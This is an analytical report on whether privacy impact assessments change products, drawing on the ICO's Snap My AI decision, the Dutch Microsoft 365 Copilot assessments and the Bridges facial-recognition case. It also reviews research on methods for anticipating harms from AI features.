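In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman offers a general explanation for findings like these. He argues that paperwork has replaced privacy protection inside technology companies. He builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws, starting from the pattern described earlier, in which firms answer a vague law with procedures and courts accept these as proof of diligence. Waldman adds that the firm's own compliance staff, lawyers and outside vendors decide what the law means in practice, and that they tend to focus on protecting the firm from lawsuits and investigations. The forms, audits and training then serve that aim instead of protecting privacy. Even where privacy law is clear, it mostly requires procedures, which a firm can complete on paper.

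Waldman regards impact assessments as one of several stand-ins for privacy protection, according to Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019). Waldman (2022) adds in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* that habit strengthens the effect, because people who keep completing assessments come to believe that privacy law consists of filling out documents. Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that technology companies are "really good at neutering process into check-box compliance".

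Waldman's evidence comes from interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, product demonstrations, and trade literature. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Waldman's later book draws on dozens of interviews and recounts how companies restrict well-trained, well-meaning privacy staff. This evidence doesn't show how common the problem is, but the EDPS surveys fit the claim that firms put their own protection first, since they found assessments that concentrated on the wrong risks. Several of the professionals interviewed in 2025 also complained that organisations assess the risks to themselves.

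### The case that assessments can work

A 2002 law requires American government agencies to assess the effects on privacy before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that agencies followed this rule very unevenly, and concluded that a required procedure isn't enough by itself.

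Bamberger and Mulligan compared the Department of State with the Department of Homeland Security to find out what else matters. Both were considering the same technology, radio chips that a scanner can read from a distance, but they complied with the duty to very different degrees. Bamberger and Mulligan identified three differences that might explain the gap: the status and independence of a privacy expert inside the agency, the expertise of the privacy staff and how widely the agency spread them across its work, and a separate structure for outside oversight.

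Evidence from two agencies and one technology can't show which of the three factors mattered most, or whether all three are necessary. Later work by the same researchers also draws on few people. According to Wairimu and colleagues, a 2012 chapter on Homeland Security is based on interviews with one chief privacy officer and three former employees. A 2015 book on companies describes nine leading privacy professionals.

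Although the two accounts reach different conclusions, both hold that a legal duty to write an assessment isn't enough to protect anyone's privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan themselves link "ceremonial" assessments to duties imposed from outside, which an organisation can fulfil to look legitimate while changing as little as possible.

Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman about what privacy professionals in companies do with the freedom that a vague law gives them. Bamberger and Mulligan report that leading professionals use it to fill gaps in the law, while Waldman finds that compliance staff use it to interpret the law narrowly and that engineers then build an even narrower version of privacy into products. The difference may come partly from whom they interviewed, since a chief privacy officer can sincerely describe a strong programme that hardly reaches the engineers three levels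 below. More interviews with either group won't settle the question. Researchers would need to compare product designs before and after assessment within the same firms.

Otherwise, the studies describe different conditions. An agency with an independent expert and outside oversight has reasons to take an assessment seriously. A company may lack those reasons, especially if it earns its money from personal data and shows its regulator little except paperwork. An assessment could therefore work at such an agency and still be a formality at such a company.

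The EDPS survey of 2024 suggests that conditions inside an organisation affect its assessments. All the institutions were subject to the same law and regulator, yet the DPO's advice improved the assessment in some and was dismissed in others. That supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view that expertise and standing matter. It also means that a completed DPIA is weak evidence of how well a firm protects people.

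### Telling a working DPIA from a formality

These studies point to several signs that an auditor, or a manager with access to the files, could look for.

| What to check | Working DPIA | Box-ticking | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold check | Lists the kinds of data and the people affected | "No personal data", with no detail | Coverage |
| Harms | Includes harm to people when the feature works as planned | Covers only hackers, fines and bad press | Detection |
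| Answers | Gives a reason that someone could dispute | Gives ticks or scores alone | Detection |
| Start date | Before the team settled the design | Days before launch | Action |
| Objections | Records the DPO's concerns and the team's replies | Has a signature or nothing | Action |
| Safeguards | Names an owner and a date, with proof that the safeguard works | Lists "possible measures" | Action |
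| Later changes | Team reopens the DPIA and tests the safeguards again | Document stays as it was at launch | Persistence |

The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the best assessments came from checklists with full written instructions, examples and counterexamples, particularly where the author had to justify each tick. This directly supports requiring written reasons, but it wasn't an experiment, and more careful institutions may have chosen better forms. Still, requiring reasons takes little extra work and lets a reviewer challenge the author's reasoning.

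A team under pressure can still invent reasons, backdate the start of the assessment or copy its safeguards from a supplier's brochure, but a change in the product is harder to fake. Suppose the first design of the retouch button kept every uploaded photograph on a server for 30 days, the DPIA recorded an objection on behalf of the bystanders, and the released version deletes each picture as soon as the edit is done. An auditor can compare the two designs and test the deletion. A single DPIA that changed nothing proves little, because the feature may have been sound to begin with. If a firm's last fifty DPIAs for high-risk features all left the design unchanged, it is more likely that nobody was using them to make decisions.

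## How particular impact assessments changed a product or failed to

Three cases allow at least a partial comparison of a product before and after its data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Britain's data protection regulator described five versions of Snap's DPIA for a chatbot, Dutch public bodies published the results of tests on Microsoft's AI assistant, and the Court of Appeal in London ruled on a police force's DPIA for live facial recognition.

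### Snap's chatbot and its five assessments

My AI is a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat that runs on a model from OpenAI. When a user asks where to find good Mexican food, Snap sends OpenAI the question along with the user's earlier messages, city and age group, plus Snap's instructions for the chatbot. If the question suggests the user might buy something, Snap also passes it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement for the reply.

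The UK kept the GDPR's rules on DPIAs after it left the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces them. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap started considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February. The first DPIA is dated 24 February, three days before the release. A senior executive testified that Snap settled the question of risk in meetings between 22 and 24 February. That left enough time for small changes, such as rewording a notice, but little time to redesign the chatbot. Snap also told the ICO that its detailed risk assessments were in separate internal documents, so it may have started considering some of the risks sooner.

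Snap wrote a second version of the impact assessment on 13 April, six days before it opened the chatbot to every Snapchat user in the UK. The third is dated 19 May and the fourth 26 May.

Teenagers were heavily overrepresented in the small group that first used My AI, so the limited release was less cautious than it sounds. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of the feature's average daily users were aged 13 to 17, according to figures Snap gave the regulator. Teenagers made up about 25.5% of the UK subscribers active on an average day in March, and about 14.5% of all daily UK users in the figure Snap reported a year later.

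The ICO met Snap on 20 April, the day after the full release, and later asked informally for a copy of the DPIA. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and offered instead to answer a list of general questions about generative AI. On 19 May the ICO used its legal powers to demand every version. Snap handed over the fourth version a week later and the earlier three, with parts blacked out, on 31 May.

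### What the regulator found missing and what Snap supplied

On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. Its provisional view, which Snap could still contest, was that the first four versions of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for My AI met none of the four content requirements in Article 35(7). The ICO proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced a DPIA that the ICO accepted. Snap delivered the fifth version on 22 November.

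| Required content | Missing, in the ICO's provisional view | Supplied in the fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | How Snap used messages for advertising; how long it kept each kind of data; what sensitive data it would handle, such as users' ethnicity or sexual orientation; public concern about generative AI | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft do with a message; retention periods, such as 180 days for metadata; user numbers; the kinds of sensitive data users might reveal |
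| Necessity and proportionality | How the chatbot differed from Snapchat's search function, and whether people would tell it more | A comparison with older services, which concluded that users would probably be more guarded with a chatbot |
| Risks to people | Advertising aimed at users aged 13 to 17; sensitive data on a large scale; teenagers not understanding what happens to their data | Seven risks, each with a reasoned rating, and a separate assessment for teenagers against the 15 standards of the ICO's children's code |
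| Measures against the risks | Any measure specific to teenagers in the two versions written before the releases; the reason for removing a warning; how Snap's policies kept conversations from being tracked | Measures for teenagers; limits on access by staff and suppliers; alternatives that Snap had rejected, with reasons |

The assessment of risks improved most. In the earlier versions, Snap rated each risk with single words such as "probable" and "significant" and gave no reasons. In the fifth, it rated each risk with and without its safeguards and explained both ratings. For example, it rated the risk that teenagers would misunderstand how their data was used as high without safeguards and low with them.

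A well-explained rating can still be wrong, and the ICO mostly checked whether Snap had considered each question, not whether its answer was right. Snap wrote that users were "likely if anything to be more tentative" with My AI than with older services. That is surprising, since one of Snap's own documents described the product as an "AI best friend". The ICO had also seen evidence that users were sharing sensitive information with My AI, but it made no finding on whether Snap's conclusion was reasonable. It accepted that Snap had now considered the matter and written down its view.

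### The high risk to teenagers

In each of the first four versions, Snap rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high both before and after its safeguards, and marked it "accepted". Article 36 requires a firm to consult the regulator in that situation. Snap had not done so before launch, and the ICO's provisional view was that it had broken the rule.

Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. Its executive testified that the team had judged the remaining risk to be medium, written it down incorrectly in the first version, and repeated the error in the next three "without anyone in the team noticing". The ICO noted some inconsistency between this and Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and decided that Snap had not broken Article 36.

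The explanation clears Snap of failing to consult, but it reflects poorly on the DPIA. This rating determined whether Snap had to consult a regulator before releasing the chatbot to the public, yet it went uncorrected through four versions and two releases. Anyone using the document to decide whether to launch should have questioned it. Snap's own account suggests that the team made its decisions in the February meetings and then wrote them up in the DPIA, which nobody read closely.

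### Whether My AI itself changed

In its final decision, dated 21 May 2024, the ICO found that Snap had a compliant DPIA "as of 22 November 2023", nearly nine months after My AI's first release. It therefore had no grounds to order Snap to stop. The ICO had provisionally criticised earlier versions of the DPIA, but it never found that Snap had broken Article 35. It also did not approve My AI as a whole, and left open, for example, whether Snap was entitled to keep conversations until a user deleted them or closed the account.

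The decision records at least two changes that users could see. One was to the notice that appears when someone first opens My AI. In three versions of the DPIA, Snap had relied on an instruction in that notice not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 Snap moved the instruction to a support page, where presumably fewer people would read it, and did not explain why. Snap revised the notice in December 2023, after the ICO had objected, and it then matched the DPIA. By February 2024 Snap had also let parents turn the chatbot off on a teenager's account.

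Other measures are harder to credit to the investigation. In the fifth version, Snap said it tells OpenAI whether a user is under 18 so that the chatbot can give age-appropriate answers. But Snap had already described this practice in July 2023, three months before the preliminary notice. The ICO's decision doesn't say when Snap introduced the controls that discourage the chatbot from writing homework essays.

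The investigation produced a much better impact assessment and probably a few modest changes to the product, all made after the chatbot had reached every user. The ICO reported no tests of My AI's answers to teenagers, so we can't tell from this case whether those answers became safer.

### Dutch buyers and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the Netherlands, customers commissioned the data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams that drafts text and answers questions from an organisation's own files. The customers were SLM Rijk, a unit of the Dutch justice ministry that negotiates with Microsoft for central government, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. Both wanted to know whether their members could use Copilot lawfully. The consultancy Privacy Company carried out the DPIAs.

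Microsoft began selling Copilot to large businesses in November 2023, and the first DPIAs came out in December 2024. That was too late to affect the original launch, but most Dutch public bodies had not yet adopted the product.

Privacy Company tested Copilot itself rather than relying on Microsoft's description. According to the trade publication PPC Land's report on the 2025 edition, the consultancy intercepted network traffic while using Copilot and counted 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic messages that software sends its maker about how people use it. It also found a problem that a reviewer could not have found from a product description alone. When asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent papers with different titles, but all five references led to the same article in the test files.

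The first edition ran to 213 published pages and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch magazine Computable. The information security service for Dutch municipalities, the IBD (2025), summarised the four high risks:

1. People who asked for the data Microsoft held about their use of Copilot got incomplete and incomprehensible results.
2. Copilot could produce false or incomplete statements about people, and users were too likely to believe them.
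3. Microsoft did not document exactly which data it collected about the use of Copilot.
4. Microsoft could keep that data for as long as an employee had an account, plus 180 days. For a long-serving employee this could exceed ten years, which made it easier to re-identify people whose names Microsoft had replaced with codes.

For each of the four, the assessors advised organisations not to use Copilot until Microsoft had fixed a specific problem, such as the lack of stated retention periods. The IBD limited this advice to uses that involve personal data, since a municipality could safely use Copilot to draft a text about a public event.

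SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government departments, said they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, although they could continue pilots of a manageable size. SLM Rijk had repeatedly approached Microsoft and suggested solutions, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. Privacy-Web reported that Amsterdam had decided not to start a pilot it had been considering, correcting reports that the city had halted one already under way.

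SLM Rijk had also begun to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped before finishing because the standard method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI. The published ratings therefore provide little information about harms such as discrimination.

### What Microsoft changed between the editions

After the negative advice, the Microsoft executive Aleš Holeček sent SLM Rijk a letter promising a series of steps by 4 April 2025, which Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Holeček wrote that the aim was to enable SLM Rijk to "advise positively" on adopting Copilot. Microsoft made firm promises on retention, but on accuracy it promised only to discuss an approach, investigate options and "provide insights".

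According to de Ranitz in *Microsoft Update*, Microsoft considered the commitments met before the deadline and said the improvements would benefit all its commercial customers. SURF did not rely on Microsoft's statement alone, and Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports a new assessment that found two medium risks and nine low ones.

| Risk | December 2024 | September 2025 | What Microsoft did in between |
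|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers to requests for data | High | Low | Improved access to the data and explained why some fields were empty |
| False statements about people | High | Medium | Promised changes to the interface that would encourage users to check answers |
| Undocumented data collection | High | Low | Published fuller documentation |
| Long retention | High | Medium | Set a general limit of 18 months |

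The retention limit is the clearest change in what Microsoft does with people's data. A record it could once have kept for over a decade should now disappear after a year and a half, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. Better documentation and access also matter, since an organisation cannot judge data collection it doesn't know about, but they did not necessarily reduce the amount Microsoft collects.

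Microsoft had not yet released the interface changes it had promised on accuracy when Privacy Company lowered the rating. It had meanwhile added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages. PPC Land reported that Microsoft had described the filter's purpose in four sentences and given customers no adequate control over it. The assessors then had to examine this new, undocumented function as well.

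The lower ratings also depended partly on what customers did. Privacy Company wrote that the risks rated low were low only if institutions took the recommended precautions, which included blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitoring the quality of its output.

SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended caution instead. Privacy Company warned that the two medium risks could return to high if Microsoft did too little. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), a statement from Microsoft, reports that both risks were still medium and the advice was unchanged at the next reassessment, in May 2026. Microsoft maintains that both the 18-month limit and the accuracy of Copilot comply with the GDPR. Kuipers (2026) reported in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that the University of Twente was preparing a pilot for 250 employees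 by September.

The ratings fell while the buyers were advising against Copilot and did not change after they had allowed it. Microsoft may have had less reason to make concessions once public bodies could use the product. The remaining problems may also have been harder to fix, since publishing better documentation can't stop a language model from making mistakes.

The same buyers have had results with other suppliers. In July 2026 the software company AFAS was modifying its personnel system after SURF found 14 high risks in it, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*. In the same month, Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* reported that SLM Rijk had approved Google Cloud for central government after a DPIA found no remaining high risks. Neither product is an AI assistant, so the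 method seems to work on ordinary software too. However, successful negotiations may get more publicity than failed ones.

### A completed assessment that failed in court

South Wales Police completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for live facial recognition, but a court found the assessment inadequate. The force's cameras scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. If a face matched nobody on the list, the system deleted that person's data almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after the force used the cameras near him twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest.

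The High Court accepted the DPIA in 2019. The judges said that an organisation must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", a standard that gives whoever writes a DPIA considerable discretion. The ICO later quoted this passage in its Snap decision.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal overturned the result in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Its reasoning on the DPIA depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the police to interfere with it only under rules that properly limit their discretion. The court found that the force's rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had written its DPIA on the assumption that its use of the system complied with Article 8, so it had neither assessed the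 risks of giving officers this freedom nor proposed measures against them. The law on police data requires a DPIA to do both.

The judges acknowledged that the police had tried to address privacy under Article 8, but the assessment rested on a mistaken premise, and more detail built on that premise would not have helped. A team could make a similar mistake with the hypothetical retouch button if it assumed that the app's age check worked and rated the danger to children accordingly.

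The court also held that the force had breached its separate duty to consider equality, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software performed worse for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court did not find that the software was biased. It also did not ban live facial recognition, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the force's use of the cameras had been disproportionate.

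### Why the results differed

All three assessments were late in some sense. Snap finished its first DPIA three days before release, the first DPIAs of Copilot came out more than a year after Microsoft began selling it, and the Court of Appeal ruled some three years after South Wales Police started using its cameras. But the Dutch assessment came before hundreds of public bodies decided whether to adopt Copilot, which mattered to Microsoft. Timing seems to matter mostly in relation to that kind of decision, so an assessment that is late for the first users can still be early enough to influence the supplier.

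The Dutch assessors were also the only ones who tested the product independently. The ICO worked from Snap's documents and testimony, and South Wales Police knew too little about its own software to say whether it treated everyone equally. Without tests, a regulator or court can show that an organisation failed to consider a danger, but will struggle to show how large the danger is or whether a safeguard has reduced it.

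The Dutch process was easier to check because the assessments were published. Anyone could compare the risk ratings in successive editions, and a municipality could use the findings without paying for its own tests. But Microsoft kept some of its planned measures confidential, so outsiders could not verify everything. The public knows about the five versions of Snap's assessment only because the ICO described them, with many figures and safeguards blacked out.

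The Dutch buyers could withhold their money, and the ICO could have stopped Snap from using UK data for My AI, which is arguably a stronger threat. Because both had leverage, the difference between the cases may lie in what they demanded. The ICO said it would lift its proposed ban once Snap produced an adequate DPIA, and Snap produced one. The Dutch buyers asked for a retention limit and usable answers to data requests, and Microsoft supplied both. Their pressure achieved less on accuracy, where Microsoft's commitments had been vague from the start.

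Three cases can't prove that specific demands work better, and the products differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Snapchat's users have no equivalent of SLM Rijk to negotiate for them, so pressure on a consumer company has to come from a regulator or from someone inside the firm who can hold up a launch. That person would do better to insist on a specific, testable change, such as deleting retouched photographs, than on a completed DPIA.

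## How reviewers identify harms before testing

Before a reviewer can insist on a specific change, someone has to work out how the feature could hurt people. At this stage, reviewers often have only a design document to work from. They can go through the document with a checklist, ask structured questions about who might use or misuse the feature, compare the feature with past incidents, interview people it would affect, or have an AI tool propose harms for them to judge.

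Studies of these methods mostly count the harms that people list. A longer list can be worse if the extra harms are trivial or far-fetched, and even a list of likely, serious harms protects nobody if the team does not change the design. So it matters whether a study measured the number of harms, their relevance, or changes to the design.

In this invented example, a messaging app plans to add reply suggestions. An AI model reads the last ten messages in a chat and offers three short replies, which the user can send with one tap. Anyone aged 13 or over can have an account. According to the design document, the messages go to the firm's server and the feature will "help people keep conversations going".

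### Codes of ethics and checklists

A code of ethics costs a firm little to give its staff. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them drawn from real questions on a programmers' forum. A randomly chosen group saw the code, while the others read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

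The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. Each group had between 29 and 56 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only what people decide after someone describes the problem to them, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem first.

A checklist is more specific, with fixed items that the reviewer or product manager answers in writing. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes one developed through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Its items cover six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch. Many participants worried about missing harms because they didn't know what to look for, and thought a checklist would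 help. Some also feared that teams would complete it superficially or game any item with a numerical target. The researchers therefore left out numerical thresholds and worded the items to start a discussion. They did not test whether teams with the checklist found more harms than teams without it.

The items on types of harm would probably reveal several problems with the reply suggestions. The suggestions may be worse in Spanish than in English (quality of service). When a girl writes that she has a date, the model may suggest "What's his name?" (stereotyping). It may also suggest an insult as a reply (denigration). The items on data and regulation would lead the team to consider the messages on the server and the rules on children's data. The published version of *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues) also warns that looking at each group separately can hide harm to people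 who belong to several. For example, the model might handle Spanish and teenage slang but not the slang of Spanish-speaking teenagers.

The checklist also includes misuse and the age of those affected. A thoughtful team could use these items to identify dangers specific to teenagers, but a hurried team could write "users aged 13+" without considering those dangers.

The checklist is free, but fitting it to a product takes work. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the same checklist. One described going through an ethics checklist in a half-day meeting at the start of each project. Others had trouble turning broad items into tasks. One liked the item about who gains or loses power through a system, but expected colleagues to ask what to do about it. Practitioners also couldn't say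 who should decide whether a team had completed an item properly.

Checklists can fail when the people completing them think the assessment doesn't concern them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that had templates, training and a helpful governance team. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. One team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The study covered a single organisation, but regulators and privacy professionals have reported similar box-ticking in data protection impact assessments.

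### Questions about particular users

Structured questions begin with a person in a situation instead of a category of harm. The reviewer lists who will use the feature, who else it affects and who might abuse it, then imagines what it does in a concrete case for each of them. For the reply suggestions, the questions and answers might look like this:

| What does the feature do when... | Possible harm | Possible design change |
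|---|---|---|
| an adult stranger asks a 14-year-old for a photo? | It suggests "Sure, one sec", so agreeing takes one tap | Show no suggestions in a teenager's chats with strangers |
| a friend writes "I don't want to be here anymore"? | It suggests "lol same" | Replace suggestions with advice on how to help |
| a group chat is mocking a classmate? | It suggests a laughing emoji, which makes joining in easier | Show no suggestions after insults |
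| a jealous boyfriend demands to know where his girlfriend is? | It suggests a reply that reveals her location | Never suggest sharing a location |
| one person in the chat has never turned it on? | It sends that person's messages to the server too | Run the model on the phone |

Like the security cameras along protest routes, the feature can do most of this harm while working as intended, so a reviewer who looks only for malfunctions would miss it.

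Some evidence suggests that people don't think this way unprompted. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) gave 42 people at Google who write prompts for AI features ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser. Most began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Fourteen of them then practised on another feature with a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about who could be affected with a list of 20 categories of harm. The other 28 practised with one of two versions of an AI tool.

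Afterwards everyone listed harms unaided again, this time for an article summariser. In all the groups, more people began by considering who would use the feature and in what situation. Yet those who had used the guide listed no more harms than before (the average fell by 0.14). The questions may have changed how they thought without making their lists longer or, as the researchers suspect, the guide may have tired some of them out.

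Such an exercise takes little time. Participants had up to 25 minutes with the guide, and a reviewer could answer a handful of questions about reply suggestions in less. The quality of the answers depends heavily on the reviewer. Several participants found it hard to imagine other people's perspectives, and one admitted considering the features from a very American point of view. Reviewers may not think to ask about situations they have never been in, such as a teenage group chat.

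### Lists of past incidents

Past incidents can make up for some of that lack of experience. The reviewer searches a public collection, such as the AI Incident Database, for failures of similar products and considers whether they could happen here. The search takes minutes. Reading the reports takes longer, and much of the effort goes into deciding which cases are relevant. In the Google study, participants rated the panel of past incidents lower than the AI tool's other parts, and some said the cases had little to do with their feature.

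Similar wording is a poor guide to similar risk. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that matches a new product to 2,034 recorded incidents by comparing eight characteristics, such as the type of technology and the intended users, as well as the text. For an email marketing tool, matching by text alone produced a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. The new system instead found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The Alexa case would still be a useful warning for a product that suggests replies to teenagers.

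An AI judge preferred the new system's choice to the text match in 212 of 246 comparisons. This result overstates the evidence for the new system, because the same AI model supplied the relevance scores the system learned from. Somewhat reassuringly, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with the model on 86% of them.

In a separate trial, 21 people with AI experience rated their own plans for assessing a product's risks higher after using the system. The trial had no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour or more on a plan may well think it has improved. Participants' comments showed that the matching had left out important characteristics, so Tang and colleagues added 13, including the vulnerable groups affected and the safeguards in place. Without the information on vulnerable groups, a search run for the reply feature would favour other chat tools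 over products that had harmed children.

Knowing about past incidents may also affect what people decide. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment on the code of ethics, one of the 11 dilemmas involved software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's did in the "Dieselgate" emissions scandal. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them was willing to build the software. The other students were significantly more willing. The code of ethics had no such effect, but the evidence about the scandal is only suggestive because students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

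Reviewers can't find a harm in an incident list if nobody has reported it. The harms of a new kind of feature often haven't been reported yet, and some victims keep harms to themselves, as a teenager pressured to send photographs might.

### Interviews with affected people

In an interview, teenagers could tell the reviewer things that no document contains. The reviewer might show them a sketch of the feature and ask about the last awkward or frightening message they received, how they answered it, and what they would have done if the screen had shown three ready-made replies. The teenagers might explain that a cheerful "Haha ok!" reads as sarcasm in their group, or that a friend would be hurt to learn that a machine had written a reply about a break-up.

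This method probably takes the most resources. Even six one-hour interviews require recruiting, parents' consent, careful handling of upsetting subjects and time to analyse the answers. That could noticeably delay the launch of a feature that took a few weeks to build. Most of the practitioners who worked on the fairness checklist thought it would be difficult to get the views of a wide range of affected people, for lack of resources or suitable research methods. This fits with how rarely such people take part in DPIAs. A few interviews can also miss rare harms, and a teenager may not tell a stranger about the worst ones.

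Researchers have tried cheaper substitutes. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects harms from Reddit comments about AI. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the researchers expect the results to underrepresent harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities.

In *ECHO* (2025), paid online workers and an AI model read short scenarios and choose up to two kinds of harm for each. The method keeps the harms that at least half of them chose, or the most popular ones if there is no clear majority. This filters out careless answers, but it can also remove a harm that only people with relevant experience recognise. If two of ten readers see that "Sure, one sec" could help an adult groom a child, their answers may matter more than the other eight. Opinions about a scenario also can't replace an account from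 someone who has lived through something similar.

None of these studies compared interviews with a method that takes less effort on the same feature, so the number of additional harms that interviews reveal is unknown. It seems sensible to save interviews for features, such as reply suggestions for teenagers, where the reviewers have little in common with the users and a mistake could be serious.

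### AI tools that propose harms

A language model can produce dozens of possible harms in minutes, and a person then decides which to take seriously. An early tool, AHA!, writes examples of how a system's failures could hurt different people. Its developers evaluated it by interviewing specialists in responsible AI. Those interviews can show whether the examples seem useful, but not whether they help reviewers find more harms.

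Farsight, the AI tool in the Google study, works while someone is writing the prompt for a new feature. It shows news reports of related incidents, then generates possible uses, the people affected by each use, and the harms to those people. The user can edit the results or add to them. For a program that detects toxic text, one possible use it generated was screening job applicants. Many participants hadn't thought of that, and some then worked out consequences for the applicants and the company.

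In the experiment, people listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the written guide, but their lists included harms generated by the tool that they had accepted. The lists they wrote unaided before and after practice are more convincing evidence. People who practised with the full version listed an average of 2.4 more harms afterwards, and those who practised with a simpler version listed 3.0 more.

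The study can't establish whether the lists were better. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which method had produced them. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that quality had stayed the same. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline.

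Some people don't want to do the exercise at all. To reach them, Nahar and colleagues tried short, vivid stories in which the participant's own system harms someone. In one story, a program that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to the lift for disabled people because few people use it, and a man gets trapped inside. Their tool writes these stories by combining types of harm with people whom developers tend to overlook, rejecting predictable plots, and picking the two most severe results.

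The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already committed to responsible AI. Everyone first looked for harms in their own project without help, then did a second task with either two vivid stories or two plain ones written by the same AI model.

| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, without stories → with stories | 7.5 → 8.3 | 5.4 → 16.6 |
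| Harms listed, without stories → with stories | 1.5 → 1.3 | 1.3 → 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Categories of harm over both tasks | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The vivid stories clearly held people's attention. The gain in new categories looks larger than it was, because the vivid group had named fewer in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, the vivid group named about 2.2 categories and the other group about 1.5. A researcher was present and asked participants to think aloud, which may have made them more thorough than they would be in their usual work. The few participants who already cared about the subject did about equally well with either kind of story.

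Nobody rated the relevance of the harms that participants listed. An AI judge rated a separate sample of stories and judged 89% of the vivid ones relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A tool that looks for surprising stories will sometimes produce irrelevant ones, which the reviewer has to spend time rejecting.

It is also unclear how complete the AI-generated lists are. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared several models' lists with harms described in the news, but this method gives no credit for anticipating harms that journalists haven't covered. Neither the Google experiment nor the story experiment used features with flaws the researchers already knew about, so neither can provide a detection rate.

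### From a list to a changed design

The evidence is weakest on whether these methods change products. After seeing Farsight's suggestions, some participants proposed safeguards without being asked, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature. Two months after the experiment with stories, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories reported changes such as stricter data checks and collecting data from a more diverse group of people. None of the three who had read plain stories described a concrete change. Nobody checked the products, and people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

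A firm could run a better test on its own launches, starting with the design of *Privy* (2025). That study randomly assigned 24 practitioners to use either an AI-assisted tool or a plain template to write privacy impact assessments for two product ideas in a 90-minute session. Thirteen privacy experts judged the assessments without knowing which method each practitioner had used. The firm would then have to compare each feature's design before and after the assessment and count the changes that address a harm the experts considered serious.

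The choice of method still rests partly on judgement. For most features, a reviewer could spend about 15 minutes on questions about particular users, then look at an AI tool's suggestions and a few past incidents. The reviewer's own list should come first, because people who have a ready-made list tend to check it instead of thinking of harms themselves. One participant who was given plain stories asked whether he could copy and paste a scenario as his answer. A short checklist at the end can catch routine omissions, such as languages nobody considered.

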